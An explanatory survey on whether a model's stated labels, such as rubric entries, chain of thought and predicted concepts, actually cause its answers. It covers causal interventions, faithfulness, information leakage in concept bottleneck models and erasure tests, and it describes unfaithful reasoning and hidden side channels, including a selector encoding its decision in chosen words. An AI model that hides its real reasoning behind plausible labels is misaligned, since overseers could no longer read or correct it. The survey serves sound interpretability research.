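# Does making a model state what it attends to guarantee that its output depends on it?

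## What it means for an answer to depend on a stated label

Many AI systems write something down before they answer. A program that grades exam scripts may first fill in a checklist, and a model that answers questions about photographs may first give the coordinates of the object it is asked about. An intermediate label is any explicit text that comes before the answer and names what the model is using or has found. Designers ask for labels partly because labels can raise accuracy and partly because people can read and correct them. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) describes the hope that when a doctor corrects one line of a diagnostic checklist, or a teacher changes one rubric entry, the final decision will change to match.

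That hope assumes that the answer comes from the label, and much research relies on this assumption. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, collected 1,000 papers that used chain of thought, the free-text reasoning a model writes before its answer. Using a language model to assess excerpts, they counted 217 papers whose central claims would fail if the reasoning did not reflect the actual computation behind the answer, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

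The way a language model produces text makes the assumption look safe. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the whole text so far, computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and starts again. By the time it reaches the answer, the label is part of the text so far. *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) gives the standard formula, here in simplified form:

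p(label, answer | question) = p(label | question) × p(answer | label, question)

The last factor contains both the question and the label, but the formula doesn't fix how much either contributes. People expect an earlier label to steer a later answer because the label appears in this factor, but it can appear there without affecting the answer.

The table shows the main kinds of label. The triangle example comes from Barez and colleagues, the program trace comes from Somov and colleagues, and the other examples are invented.

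| Kind of label | Example | Answer that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric entry | "States that ice is less dense than water: true" | A score |
| Quoted passage or citation | "Clause 9: notice must arrive by 1 March" | "The notice came too late" |
| Image region | "The cup is at (412, 230)" | "The cup is left of the plate" |
| Chain of thought | "The legs are 5 and 12 cm, so the hypotenuse is 13 cm" | "The perimeter is 30 cm" |
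| Execution trace of a program | "Line 3: x = 3, y = 4" | "The function returns 8" |

A grading rubric is a simple example because anyone can add up the points. Suppose the exam question is why ice floats. The rubric gives three points for saying that ice is less dense than water (A), two for saying that the molecules are further apart in ice (B), and one for saying that hydrogen bonds hold them apart (C). A student writes one sentence about density and one about spacing, but nothing about bonds. The model marks A true, B true and C false, and gives a score of 5.

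Now suppose someone changes B to false, leaves everything else alone, and has the model write the score again. The rubric now adds up to 3, and the model may either write 3 to match or still write 5. Somov and colleagues report a real case in which the score changed to match. Qwen-3 8B, an open model, had marked seven of eight entries true for a chemistry answer and given it 7. After they changed one of the seven to false, it gave 6. One case does not show how the model usually behaves, but much of the research on stated labels uses more elaborate versions of this edit.

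### Three meanings of "what the model attends to"

In a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, attention is a set of weights. At each position, each attention head gives every earlier position a weight and mixes in information from those positions in proportion. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether these weights show what mattered to the output. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes that attribution by attention is accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others.

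The mismatch between attention and effect can be large. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) concerns a transformer trained on a number theory problem, with a row of numbered coefficients as input. Coefficient 31 had the largest measured effect on the output but received almost no attention. Coefficient 11 was one of the two that received the most attention, but it was not among the ten with the largest effect. In other cases, attention is just spread too widely. In *Learning What Matters* (2026), 90 per cent of the attention covered 13 to 15 of the 32 input blocks, while the evidence that measurably mattered filled fewer than two.

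A model's own account of what it used is distinct from its attention weights and can be wrong in different ways. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) deleted single words from a model's context to find which deletions changed the most probable next word, then asked the same model whether each of those deletions would change it. Depending on the model and the test set, Qwen models wrongly answered no for 31 to 80 per cent of these words, and Gemma models for 11 to 46 per cent. In one case, deleting "and" changed the next word from "complete" to "significant". Such a change may not affect the final answer, and the rates were lower, at 9 to 68 per cent, when the team measured influence over whole responses. Human annotators judged 87 per cent of a sample of the words that one model had dismissed to be superfluous to the reasoning,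 so the model's denials were often sensible readings of the text even though they wrongly predicted its own output.

In the remaining sense, an answer depends on a piece of information if changing that information changes the answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) defines influence by whether the original answer survives when we remove one piece of information, keep everything else, and sample the answer several times. This definition doesn't require attention weights or the model's own account of what it used. As the paper acknowledges, it counts information as having no influence if that information only supports an answer the model would have given anyway. Even so, this is the sense that matters for the rubric, because a teacher who corrects an entry wants to know what effect the correction will have.

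### Input, label and answer as a causal graph

In a causal diagram, arrows run from the input X to the label M, from M to the answer Y, and directly from X to Y. M is a mediator, meaning that part of X's effect on Y may pass through it. For the grader, X is the exam question, the student's text and the blank rubric; M is the three filled entries; and Y is the score.

Watching the model work cannot separate these arrows. Suppose it grades a thousand scripts. Good scripts earn more true entries and higher scores, so M and Y rise and fall together. They would do so even if the model never consulted its rubric, because X drives both. An intervention breaks the tie: it sets one variable to a chosen value and holds the rest fixed, which the notation do(M = m) expresses. The answer causally depends on the label if, for the same input, two settings of the label give different answers:

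P(Y | X, do(M = m)) ≠ P(Y | X, do(M = m′))

This kind of experiment only requires editing text when the subject is a language model, whereas in medicine it requires a trial with patients. Somov and colleagues put the edited checklist at the start of the model's reply and followed it with the words "Final grade", so the model only had to write the number.

If the score stays at 5 after the edit, the model probably bypassed the rubric and computed the score from the student's text. It may also have made an addition error, which Somov and colleagues checked for by handing the addition to an external tool. The model can use the rubric and the bypass together. If the score drops from 5 to 4, it depends causally on entry B but still differs from the score the rubric gives.

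Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, sorted models by whether they could detect a direct effect of the instruction or the written reasoning on the answer. In a chain, only the reasoning affects the answer directly. In a common cause, only the instruction does, and the reasoning is a by-product. In full connection both do, and in isolation neither does. The researchers tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, now an old model, by corrupting its written reasoning and, separately, by planting a wrong suggestion in the instruction while leaving the reasoning unchanged.

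| Task | Accuracy, untouched | Reasoning corrupted | Wrong suggestion planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | 74.2% | 1.8% | 74.6% |
| Addition of long numbers | 78.2% | 76.4% | 22.8% |

In the same model, the word problems look like a chain and the additions look like a common cause. Across 24 pairings of model and task, Bao and colleagues found full connection in ten and a chain in four. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, repeated the analysis on DeepSeek-R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, and found a chain on five of six tasks. The structure therefore depends on both the model and the task, and a structure found on one task can't be assumed to hold on another without testing.

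These classifications rest on significance tests, so a missing arrow means only that the experiment did not detect a dependence. The teams also altered the instruction but never the problem, so a model that answers directly from the problem and ignores its own reasoning would be classified as "isolation", although in terms of X, M and Y it is a case of bypass.

### The evidence and the naming of it

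A label usually refers to part of the input, which is called the named evidence. For entry B, the named evidence is the student's sentence about spacing, which is separate from the word "true" in the rubric. People often confuse whether the score depends on that sentence with whether it depends on the model having marked entry B.

Deleting the sentence from the script and having the model grade it again tests whether the score depends on the sentence. Flipping the entry while leaving the script unchanged tests whether the score depends on the entry. If the score falls to 3 in the first test but stays at 5 in the second, the model used the sentence, but not through the entry. The reverse can also happen. If the sentence is deleted but entry B is held at true, the model may still award the two points, which then depend on the entry rather than on anything the student wrote.

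Whether an answer depends on the coordinates a model writes is a separate question from whether it depends on the region they mark. *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?* (Yan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested models that write down coordinates while they reason about a picture. Each time a model wrote a coordinate, the researchers replaced it with a random one and let the model continue. One open model, TreeVGR-7B-RL, lost 0.17 percentage points of accuracy on a benchmark of spatial questions, which is within the margin of error, and 3.19 points on a counting benchmark. Writing the correct coordinates therefore contributed almost nothing to its answers on the spatial questions. The model may still have used the regions it named, because the whole picture stayed in view. Testing that would require hiding those regions.

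An answer is grounded when it causally depends, in the right direction, on the evidence named in its label. Flipping labels without also testing the evidence cannot establish this.

### Consistency, faithfulness and completeness

Consistency is the easiest property to check. An answer is consistent when it agrees with what the label implies, whether or not the label caused it. For example, simple addition shows that true, true and false are consistent with a score of 5. Consistency therefore proves little about cause, but a failure of consistency can be more informative. Barez and colleagues describe a model that works out a hypotenuse as 16 and then, without comment, adds the correct 13 to get the perimeter. In the addition task of Bao and colleagues, more than 60 per cent of GPT-3.5-Turbo's faulty workings led to correct sums. A mistake in applying the label seldom produces the right answer,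 so something other than the written steps must have supplied it.

An explanation is faithful only if the reasons it states match what actually produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because nothing in it would make the judge doubt it. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since a person who could recognise the true explanation would already understand the model and would not need one. Similarly, a teacher who reads a completed rubric and agrees with every entry has confirmed that the entries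 fit the script, but still doesn't know where the score came from.

An answer can depend on a label even when the label is unfaithful. Suppose someone adds the note "A previous examiner gave full marks" to the top of the script. The model now marks entry C true, though the student never mentioned hydrogen bonds, and gives a score of 6. Changing C back to false returns the score to 5. The score is consistent with the rubric and causally depends on entry C. But the entry indicates that the student mentioned hydrogen bonds, when the model actually marked it true because of the note.

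Completeness means that the stated reasons leave out nothing that mattered to the answer. A grader that follows its rubric and then quietly takes off a point for bad spelling is incomplete. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, give the idea a formula, which in the present notation is

I(X; Y | M) ≈ 0

The formula means that, to someone who already knows the label, the input gives almost no further information about the answer. The spelling penalty violates this condition. The examiner's note does not, because it affects the score only through entry C, and anyone who knows the three entries can predict the score. Yet someone reading the rubric would not learn that the note existed. The formula can establish that no information bypassed the label, but it doesn't test whether the label shows where its contents came from.

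Jia and colleagues treat completeness and causal dependence, which they call necessity, as logically independent, and only causal dependence requires an intervention. Researchers dispute how completeness relates to faithfulness. Barez and colleagues count it among the conditions for faithful reasoning, but they ask a model to state only the critical causes, not every internal computation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling reasoning unfaithful merely because it omits one cause. They argue that any short text has to compress a computation spread across a whole network. In their experiments, reasoning that never mentioned a planted hint still carried part of the hint's effect to the answer. As in the example of the examiner's note, such reasoning seems to have contributed to the answer, though a teacher would still want to know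 about the note.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, rather than expecting a yes or no, because they regard a strictly faithful explanation as a "unicorn". For example, a grader might follow its rubric closely on one-line answers about ice but bypass it on long essays. A teacher could then rely on corrected rubric entries for the short answers and regrade the essays by hand.

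## What the architecture guarantees and where the guarantee stops

With x for the input, m for the label and y for the answer, the standard formula for a model that writes a label before its answer is

p(m, y | x) = p(m | x) × p(y | x, m)

A language model's architecture does not guarantee that the second factor varies with m. Whether it does depends on training, and the training data often do little to favor either outcome.

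### Two graders with the same loss

Suppose a developer trains a grader on scripts that examiners have already marked. Training adjusts the network to reduce its loss, which measures how improbable the network finds the examiners' text. For a script x with rubric m and score y, the loss is

−log p(m | x) − log p(y | x, m)

If the examiners are perfectly consistent, a given script always receives the same rubric, so m = g(x) for some function g. The training data then contain only pairs of the form (x, g(x)), and the network's output on any other pair doesn't affect the loss.

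The ice rubric gives three points for density (A), two for spacing (B) and one for hydrogen bonds (C). Two graders could fill it in equally well but arrive at the score differently. One works out the score from the script and ignores the completed rubric, while the other only adds up the points on the rubric.

| Points the script makes | Rubric (A, B, C) | In the training data? | Score from script only | Score from rubric only |
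|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density, spacing | true, true, false | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| Density | true, false, false | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Density, spacing | true, false, false | No | 5 | 3 |
| Density | true, true, false | No | 3 | 5 |

The graders agree on every pair in the training data, so they have the same loss. They also behave identically on new scripts, as long as they fill in the rubric correctly. They differ only when the rubric is edited, as in the last two rows. Many other graders fit the data equally well, such as one that gives the correct score when the rubric matches the script and 0 when it does not.

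A grader that ignores the rubric cannot bring its average loss on the score below H(Y | X), the uncertainty about the score that remains once the script is known. A grader that uses both the script and the rubric can reach H(Y | X, M). Using the rubric can therefore lower the best achievable loss by I(Y; M | X), the information about the score that the rubric adds to the script. This is zero when the script determines the rubric.

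Disagreements between real examiners help train the grader to use the rubric. If two examiners differ over whether a sentence earns entry B, and so give different scores, the data contain one script with two rubrics and two scores. A grader that ignores the rubric cannot predict both. Where such cases are rare, the loss only slightly penalizes ignoring the rubric, and the result depends largely on which method the network learns more easily. Adding three numbers is easier than judging a script, so this grader may well use its rubric. A network that can already answer without the label gains less from using it.

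### Why an edit to text measures its effect exactly

Editing the rubric separates the two graders, and editing text has an advantage over most experiments. In medicine, doctors tend to give a drug to sicker patients, so the recovery rate among people who took it differs from the rate that would follow if everyone took it. Observing a value and imposing it are different things there. For a language model they are the same:

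p(y | x, m) = p(y | x, do(M = m))

The model computes the next token from the text so far. If that text contains "B: false", the probability of each score is the same whether the model or a researcher wrote those words. No hidden cause affects both the words and the score, so a researcher can identify the effect of new text exactly by editing it in.

This holds only if x and m include everything in the model's context. Many models reason before they write a visible reply, and some products hide that reasoning. If the hidden reasoning stays in the context, it can influence both the rubric and the score. Someone who sees only the script and the rubric then faces the same problem as the medical researcher.

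The identity also means that an experiment doesn't always need an edit. Suppose a grader marks one script twenty times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and entry B comes out true in fourteen runs and false in six. If the rest of the rubric is the same in every run, comparing the scores in the two groups estimates the effect of entry B. The runs have to be on the same script because differences in writing quality between scripts affect both the rubric and the score.

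It is harder to tell from an edit how the model ordinarily behaves. A script that discusses spacing, followed by a rubric that marks spacing as absent, may be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in training. For example, in the grader that gives 0 when the rubric and the script disagree, editing entry B changes the score from 5 to 0, so the score causally depends on the rubric. Yet on unedited scripts this grader may compute every score from the student's text and use the rubric only to check for a mismatch. Using labels that the model sampled itself avoids this problem, but if the model marks B true in every run, there are no runs with B false to compare.

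### Passing on only the selected words

Designers can enforce dependence by withholding the input x from the step that produces the answer, so that p(y | x, m) becomes p(y | m). One way is to hand the final step to an external tool, such as a calculator that adds up the rubric scores. Another is to use two networks and give the second only what the first passes on.

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built such a pair for text. A generator selects some of the words in a document, and an encoder predicts the answer from those words alone. The two networks train together, under penalties that favour short, coherent selections, and the generator is never shown which words to select.

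Joint training of this kind is unstable because each word is either kept or dropped, so the generator cannot adjust its choice gradually. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, therefore separated the steps. They trained one network on whole documents and used it only to score the importance of each word. A simple rule kept the highest-scoring words or passage, and a new classifier learned from the kept text alone. The importance scores could come from attention weights, even though these are an unreliable guide to what mattered, because the guarantee covers only the new classifier, which can use only the text it receives.

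The restriction lowered scores only slightly on some tasks and more on others. Scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed cases and false alarms. Given 30 per cent of each film review, the best version scored 0.94, against 0.95 for a network given the full text. Given 10 per cent of each abstract of a medical trial, it scored 0.68 against 0.73, and given 20 per cent of each sentence in a set of single sentences from film reviews, 0.81 against 0.90.

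Jain and colleagues also asked people to answer from the selected text. On film reviews, people were right 92 per cent of the time with the selected passages, 84 per cent with random passages of the same length and 99 per cent with passages chosen by human annotators. On a reading comprehension task, they were right 69 per cent of the time with the selected passages, 65 per cent with random ones and 87 per cent with the annotators' choices. The classifier depended on the selected passages, but on the reading task those passages helped people only slightly more than random ones.

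The guarantee also does not cover the selector, which reads the whole document. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot readily explain why it selected a particular passage. The choice of words can itself carry the answer. For example, a selector could judge whether a script should pass, then send the second network the word "the" for a good script and "of" for a bad one. The second network can learn this code and predict perfectly. Its answer depends entirely on the selected word, and swapping the word would reverse it, even though the word is not evidence about ice.

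Training the two networks together rewards such a code because it allows accurate predictions from few selected words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) reports signs of a similar failure, which it calls degeneration, in the method of Lei and colleagues. The model predicted whether a beer review gave a high score, and the generator was penalized for selecting more than a fifth of the words or more than three separate pieces. The generator tended to select colour words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". Most reviews of a beer's appearance begin with its colour, so these words probably had little to do with how much the reviewer liked it. They look like poor reasons for the predicted score, though this is weaker evidence of the failure than a deciphered code would be.

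In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) trace failures of this type to a mismatch between two causal stories. People who see highlighted words assume that the model found evidence and then reached a decision, but the selector may have decided first and then picked words to transmit the decision. They propose that an explanation should be faithful to the model's causal chain, and that this chain should match the behaviour people infer from the explanation. In the example of "the" and "of", the highlighted word is faithful to what the second network used, but it does not meet the latter requirement.

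### Concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models apply the same idea to named properties instead of selected words. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained one network to predict concepts from an image and a second to predict the answer from those concepts. For knee x-rays, they used ten concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, to predict the severity of arthritis. For photographs of birds, they used 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, to predict which of 200 species the bird belonged to.

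If ĉ denotes the predicted concepts, the model is

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The input affects the answer only through ĉ. A radiologist who decides that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can change its value in ĉ and see the new prediction. Koh and colleagues contrast this with a model that predicts the answer from the concepts and the image together. They note that nobody can intervene on one concept in isolation in that model, because the image still affects the answer through a side channel. A language model with both the script and the rubric in its context has such a side channel.

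Accuracy held up fairly well. On the x-rays, the best bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.42 grades, against 0.44 for an ordinary network. On the birds, the error rate was 19.9 per cent when the two networks were trained jointly, and 24.0 per cent when the second network was trained independently on the annotators' concept values instead of the first network's predictions. An ordinary network had an error rate of 17.5 per cent.

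Koh and colleagues say these interventions are valid only to the extent that the predicted concepts match the true ones. The architecture guarantees that f uses the number in the slot named "bone spur", but the name describes what the designers trained the slot to predict, and the number may also carry other information.

### Leakage

In most of these models the first network passes on a probability, such as 0.83, instead of true or false. A probability can carry more information than the concept it stands for. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage about the answer as

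I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here C is the true concept, Ĉ is the predicted concept that the network passes on, and Y is the answer. Mutual information, I, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Leakage occurs when the predicted concept reveals more about the answer than the true concept does.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated leakage with images of handwritten digits. The task was to decide whether a digit was odd or even, and the only two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, which left four even and four odd digits, in equal numbers, and made both concepts false for every image. Because the true concepts never varied, they contained no information about whether a digit was odd or even, so I(C; Y) = 0. A classifier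 that used them could only guess, with 50 per cent accuracy.

The bottleneck model reached 69 per cent. With odd and even equally common, the answer contains one bit of uncertainty. By a standard bound, 69 per cent accuracy means that the predicted concepts carried at least

1 − h(0.31) ≈ 0.11 bits

about the answer, where h(0.31) is the uncertainty of an event with probability 0.31. The true concepts carried none.

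The extra information came from small differences between the probabilities. The first network could answer "no" to both questions for every image, but it might give one image a probability of 0.002 and another 0.0004. These differences reflected the overall shapes of the digits, which are related to whether a digit is odd or even, and the second network learned to use them. The first network had not been rewarded for passing on the answer, because it had finished training before the researchers introduced the odd-or-even task.

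Leakage becomes more useful when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent true-or-false concepts and asked whether at least two were true. Any two of the concepts determine the answer when they agree but not when they disagree, so a model with information about only two can be right at most 75 per cent of the time. A bottleneck model with slots for only two concepts exceeded 90 per cent when training did not weight concept accuracy too heavily. The values in those slots also carried information about the third concept.

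Parisini and colleagues describe how this could mislead a doctor. A model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts do not cover. During training, the model may learn to store signs of spread in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade also changes the stored information, so the recommendation may shift for a reason unrelated to the grade.

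Checking that the concepts are accurate doesn't rule this out. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), Debole, Passerini and colleagues give the example of a model that labels celebrity photographs and stores the name of a basketball team in its value for "young". They tested models whose concept labels came from other AI systems and found no strong link between the accuracy of the concepts and their quality on measures such as leakage.

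### Hard labels and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to round each probability to true or false before passing it on. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) repeated the digit experiment with a different final classifier. Accuracy was 67.3 per cent with probabilities and 50.5 per cent with rounded values, so rounding removed essentially all the leakage.

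Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty. On an artificial dataset where one class consisted of cases with ambiguous concepts, rounding reduced accuracy from 99.7 to 51.9 per cent. Lockhart and colleagues then ran the first network repeatedly with random parts switched off, rounded each result and took the average. This raised accuracy to 95.2 per cent on the ambiguous cases but left it at 50.2 per cent on the digits.

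Written rubrics already use hard labels, since the model writes "true" rather than a number like 0.83. Three true-or-false entries can carry at most three bits, enough to distinguish eight cases. A long chain of thought can carry far more, because every choice of wording can hold information. But three bits are enough for a grader to decide on a score first and then encode it by choosing entries that add up to it. If someone then edited an entry, the score would change as expected, even though the entries would not describe the script.

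Labels that mean nothing to people can also predict well. Mahinpei and colleagues replaced the concepts with random divisions of the space of possible images. With 100 of these, a model using hard labels reached 78 per cent accuracy on an odd-or-even task, and one using probabilities reached 92 per cent. The 78 per cent doesn't count as leakage under the definition, because it came from the true values of the random concepts. The definition compares predicted concepts with true ones, so it can't be used to tell whether the true ones mean anything.

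Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual training objective is at fault. It rewards each slot for containing its concept, but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. In the worst case, a slot could encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective. They add a penalty that reduces

I(Z; X | C)

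where Z is the value in the slot. This is the information about the input that remains in the slot for someone who already knows the concept. At zero, the slot contains the concept and nothing else about the input. The penalty acts on the cause of leakage, whereas rounding only limits how much can pass through.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Removing leakage lowers accuracy when the concepts are incomplete, as they usually are. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) compared two models on the bird photographs, using only 22 concepts. A model without leakage identified 47.6 per cent of species correctly. A hybrid, with 500 additional unnamed values, identified 73.3 per cent, and its concepts were almost as accurate. The hybrid also improved more when its concepts were corrected, because its training penalised wrong answers when all its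 concepts were set to their true values.

Both models end with a weighted sum, so Espinosa Zarlenga could compare their weights directly. For a typical species, 4.3 of the hybrid's five most important values were also among the five most important concepts in the model without leakage. Two versions of the model without leakage, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.5. Without the extra penalty, the hybrid shared only 2.0 with that model. This is good evidence that the hybrid relied on its named concepts, although it also used its side channel.

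In the essay, Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the additional values supply what the concepts leave out about the answer and the information about each concept is in the part that a correction changes. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that these conditions alone cannot guarantee useful corrections, because the outcome also depends on how the final step uses the values.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that correcting a concept can increase the error by any amount, even when the second condition holds exactly and the first holds as closely as one likes. For example, suppose a hypothetical version of the ice grader wrongly marks entry B false, but its side channel detects the sentence about spacing and adds the missing two points. The score is 5, which is right. If a teacher then corrects entry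 B to true, the side channel still adds its two points, and the score rises to 7, although the maximum is 6.

A model trained to do well after someone corrects every concept can still make more errors when someone corrects only a few, which is how people would normally use it. Verghese and colleagues add a penalty for any correction along the way that increases the error. Combining it with the earlier penalty substantially reduced the harm from partial corrections without reducing accuracy.

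### No leakage and no dependence

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built a benchmark in which the true rule is known. Models classify pictures of cartoon robots into two types, using concepts such as the shape of the feet. One experiment rounded a model's concept probabilities to true or false. Rounding corrects no mistakes, so a model that used only the stated concepts should perform as before. The accuracy of the standard bottleneck model, trained on correctly labelled concepts, did not change. A variant that learns from concepts labelled by another AI system lost 11 percentage points of accuracy on the affected robots, and lost 15 points when it received the true values instead. This variant had relied on extra information in its concept probabilities, which both replacements removed.

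The pattern also appeared on real photographs. In a single run on 25 species of birds, correcting every concept raised accuracy from 39.6 to 70.6 per cent in a model with human-labelled concepts, but lowered it from 84.8 to 44.5 per cent in a model with automatically labelled concepts.

Skirzyński and colleagues also measured leakage about the answer in four architectures, again in a single run. Three scored between 0.05 and 0.11. ECBM, an energy-based variant, scored 0.002, meaning its concepts contained almost no extra information about the answer. This low score does not show that ECBM's answer depends on its concepts, because ECBM predicts the answer from the image and switches to its concepts only after someone intervenes on them.

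## Erasure tests on the words a model says it used

A language model that answers with the whole input in its context has no bottleneck, so its design doesn't determine which parts of the input its answer depends on. Researchers have to find out by experiment. They usually use erasure, in which they delete the words that supposedly mattered, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. These words, called a rationale, may come from an algorithm that scores every word in the text or from the model itself when asked what it relied on.

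### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned erasure into two standard scores. Their benchmark combines seven datasets, among them film reviews, factual claims and reports of medical trials, in which people have marked the text that supports each answer. For an input x, a rationale r and the model's original answer ŷ, the scores are

comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without r)

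sufficiency = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | r alone)

Suppose a model gives a film review a probability of 0.90 of being positive. Without the rationale the probability drops to 0.35, and with the rationale alone it is 0.82. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08. Both results favour the rationale. The name "sufficiency" is misleading, because a lower score is better.

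A rationale that contained the entire review would do very well on both scores and explain nothing, so a fair comparison has to control its length. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words in turn and average the drops:

(1/6) × Σ [p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without r_k)], for k = 0 to 5

The rationale r_0 is empty, so its term is zero. If the five deletions lower the probability by 0.05, 0.20, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.60, the average over all six terms is 1.80 / 6 = 0.30. The benchmark averages sufficiency in the same way and repeats both calculations with the words in random order.

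The next table gives averaged comprehensiveness for a classifier built on BERT, an early transformer. The gradient method measures how much the output changes when each word's representation changes slightly. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple formula to the results.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
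| Factual claims | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

On the factual claims, deleting the words with the most attention had barely more effect than deleting random ones. On the film reviews, attention agreed more closely than LIME with the words people had marked, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random words. Attention therefore picked more plausible words, although the words LIME picked had more influence on the model's output.

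LIME may lead partly because it estimates importance by altering the text, much as the test does. In *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, Manna and Sett (2024) relay the more general worry that erasure scores may measure how closely an explanation method resembles the test.

### The quarrel over attention

ERASER followed a year of debate over whether attention weights show which words mattered to a model's output. Researchers tested this with erasure, a method in use since at least 2016. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. They deleted each word in turn, ranked the words by how much the output changed, and compared that ranking with the attention weights using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.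 The average τ was about 0.3 on film reviews, 0.16 on questions about news articles, and 0.05 and 0.14 for the two classes in a set of posts about baseball and hockey.

Jain and Wallace acknowledged that irrelevant words can lower the correlation between attention and deletion. But the same noise should also have affected the correlation between gradients and deletion, which was generally more than 0.2 higher. Attention agreed with deletion much better in a simpler network that only averages its word representations. They explain that a recurrent network mixes information from the surrounding words into each position before it applies attention. A large weight on the position of "waste" is therefore not necessarily a large weight on the word itself.

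In their other experiments, Jain and Wallace kept the text the same and changed the attention weights. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", but they found a very different set that emphasised "was" and gave the same output of 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the largest attention weight to zero and checked whether the model's decision changed, then did the same with a randomly chosen weight. If attention tracks importance, it should often happen that only removing the largest weight changes the decision, and almost never that only removing the random one does. They called the results for single weights tentatively positive, but in many cases neither removal changed the decision.

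Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted that attention weights correlate weakly with the effect of deleting words, but disputed the experiments with altered weights. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, whereas Jain and Wallace had detached the weights and searched for new ones separately for each text. The film reviews average 179 words, and the classifier reduces each one to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation does not refute the first.

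They then checked whether the networks needed attention. When they fixed every attention weight at the same value, the F1 score for sorting news into business and world stories fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so altering the weights could hardly matter on that task. The score fell further on hospital records of possible diabetes, from 0.775 to 0.706.

Finally, they passed the learned weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On the diabetes records, this network scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.404 with equal weights, and 0.503 with weights from a network trained to attend differently while making similar predictions. The original weights therefore held information about which words were useful. On anaemia records, however, the deliberately different weights worked just as well as the originals.

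Neither side disputed that attention poorly predicted the effect of deleting words. Bastings and Filippova (2020) concluded in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that anyone who wants faithful importance scores for input words should use methods designed to produce them.

### Words that the model names itself

A researcher can ask a chat model which words were important. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) tested such answers in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, using three separate sessions. In one, the model classified a film review as positive, negative, neutral or unknown. In another, it read the same review and listed the words whose removal would make the sentiment impossible to determine. The researchers then replaced those words with "[REDACTED]" and asked the model to classify the edited review in a third session. The list passed if the model could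 no longer do so.

The "unknown" option makes the result easier to interpret. Without it, a model with no evidence left must still choose positive or negative, and it may pick its original answer by default.

Results varied with the model and the task. The words that Llama 2 70B, the largest model, named passed the erasure test on simple synthetic stories and on judging whether one passage implies another, but not on film reviews. Mistral 7B did far better than every other model on the reviews, though it is a tenth of the size of Llama 2 70B. Madsen and colleagues concluded that people should not trust such explanations in general.

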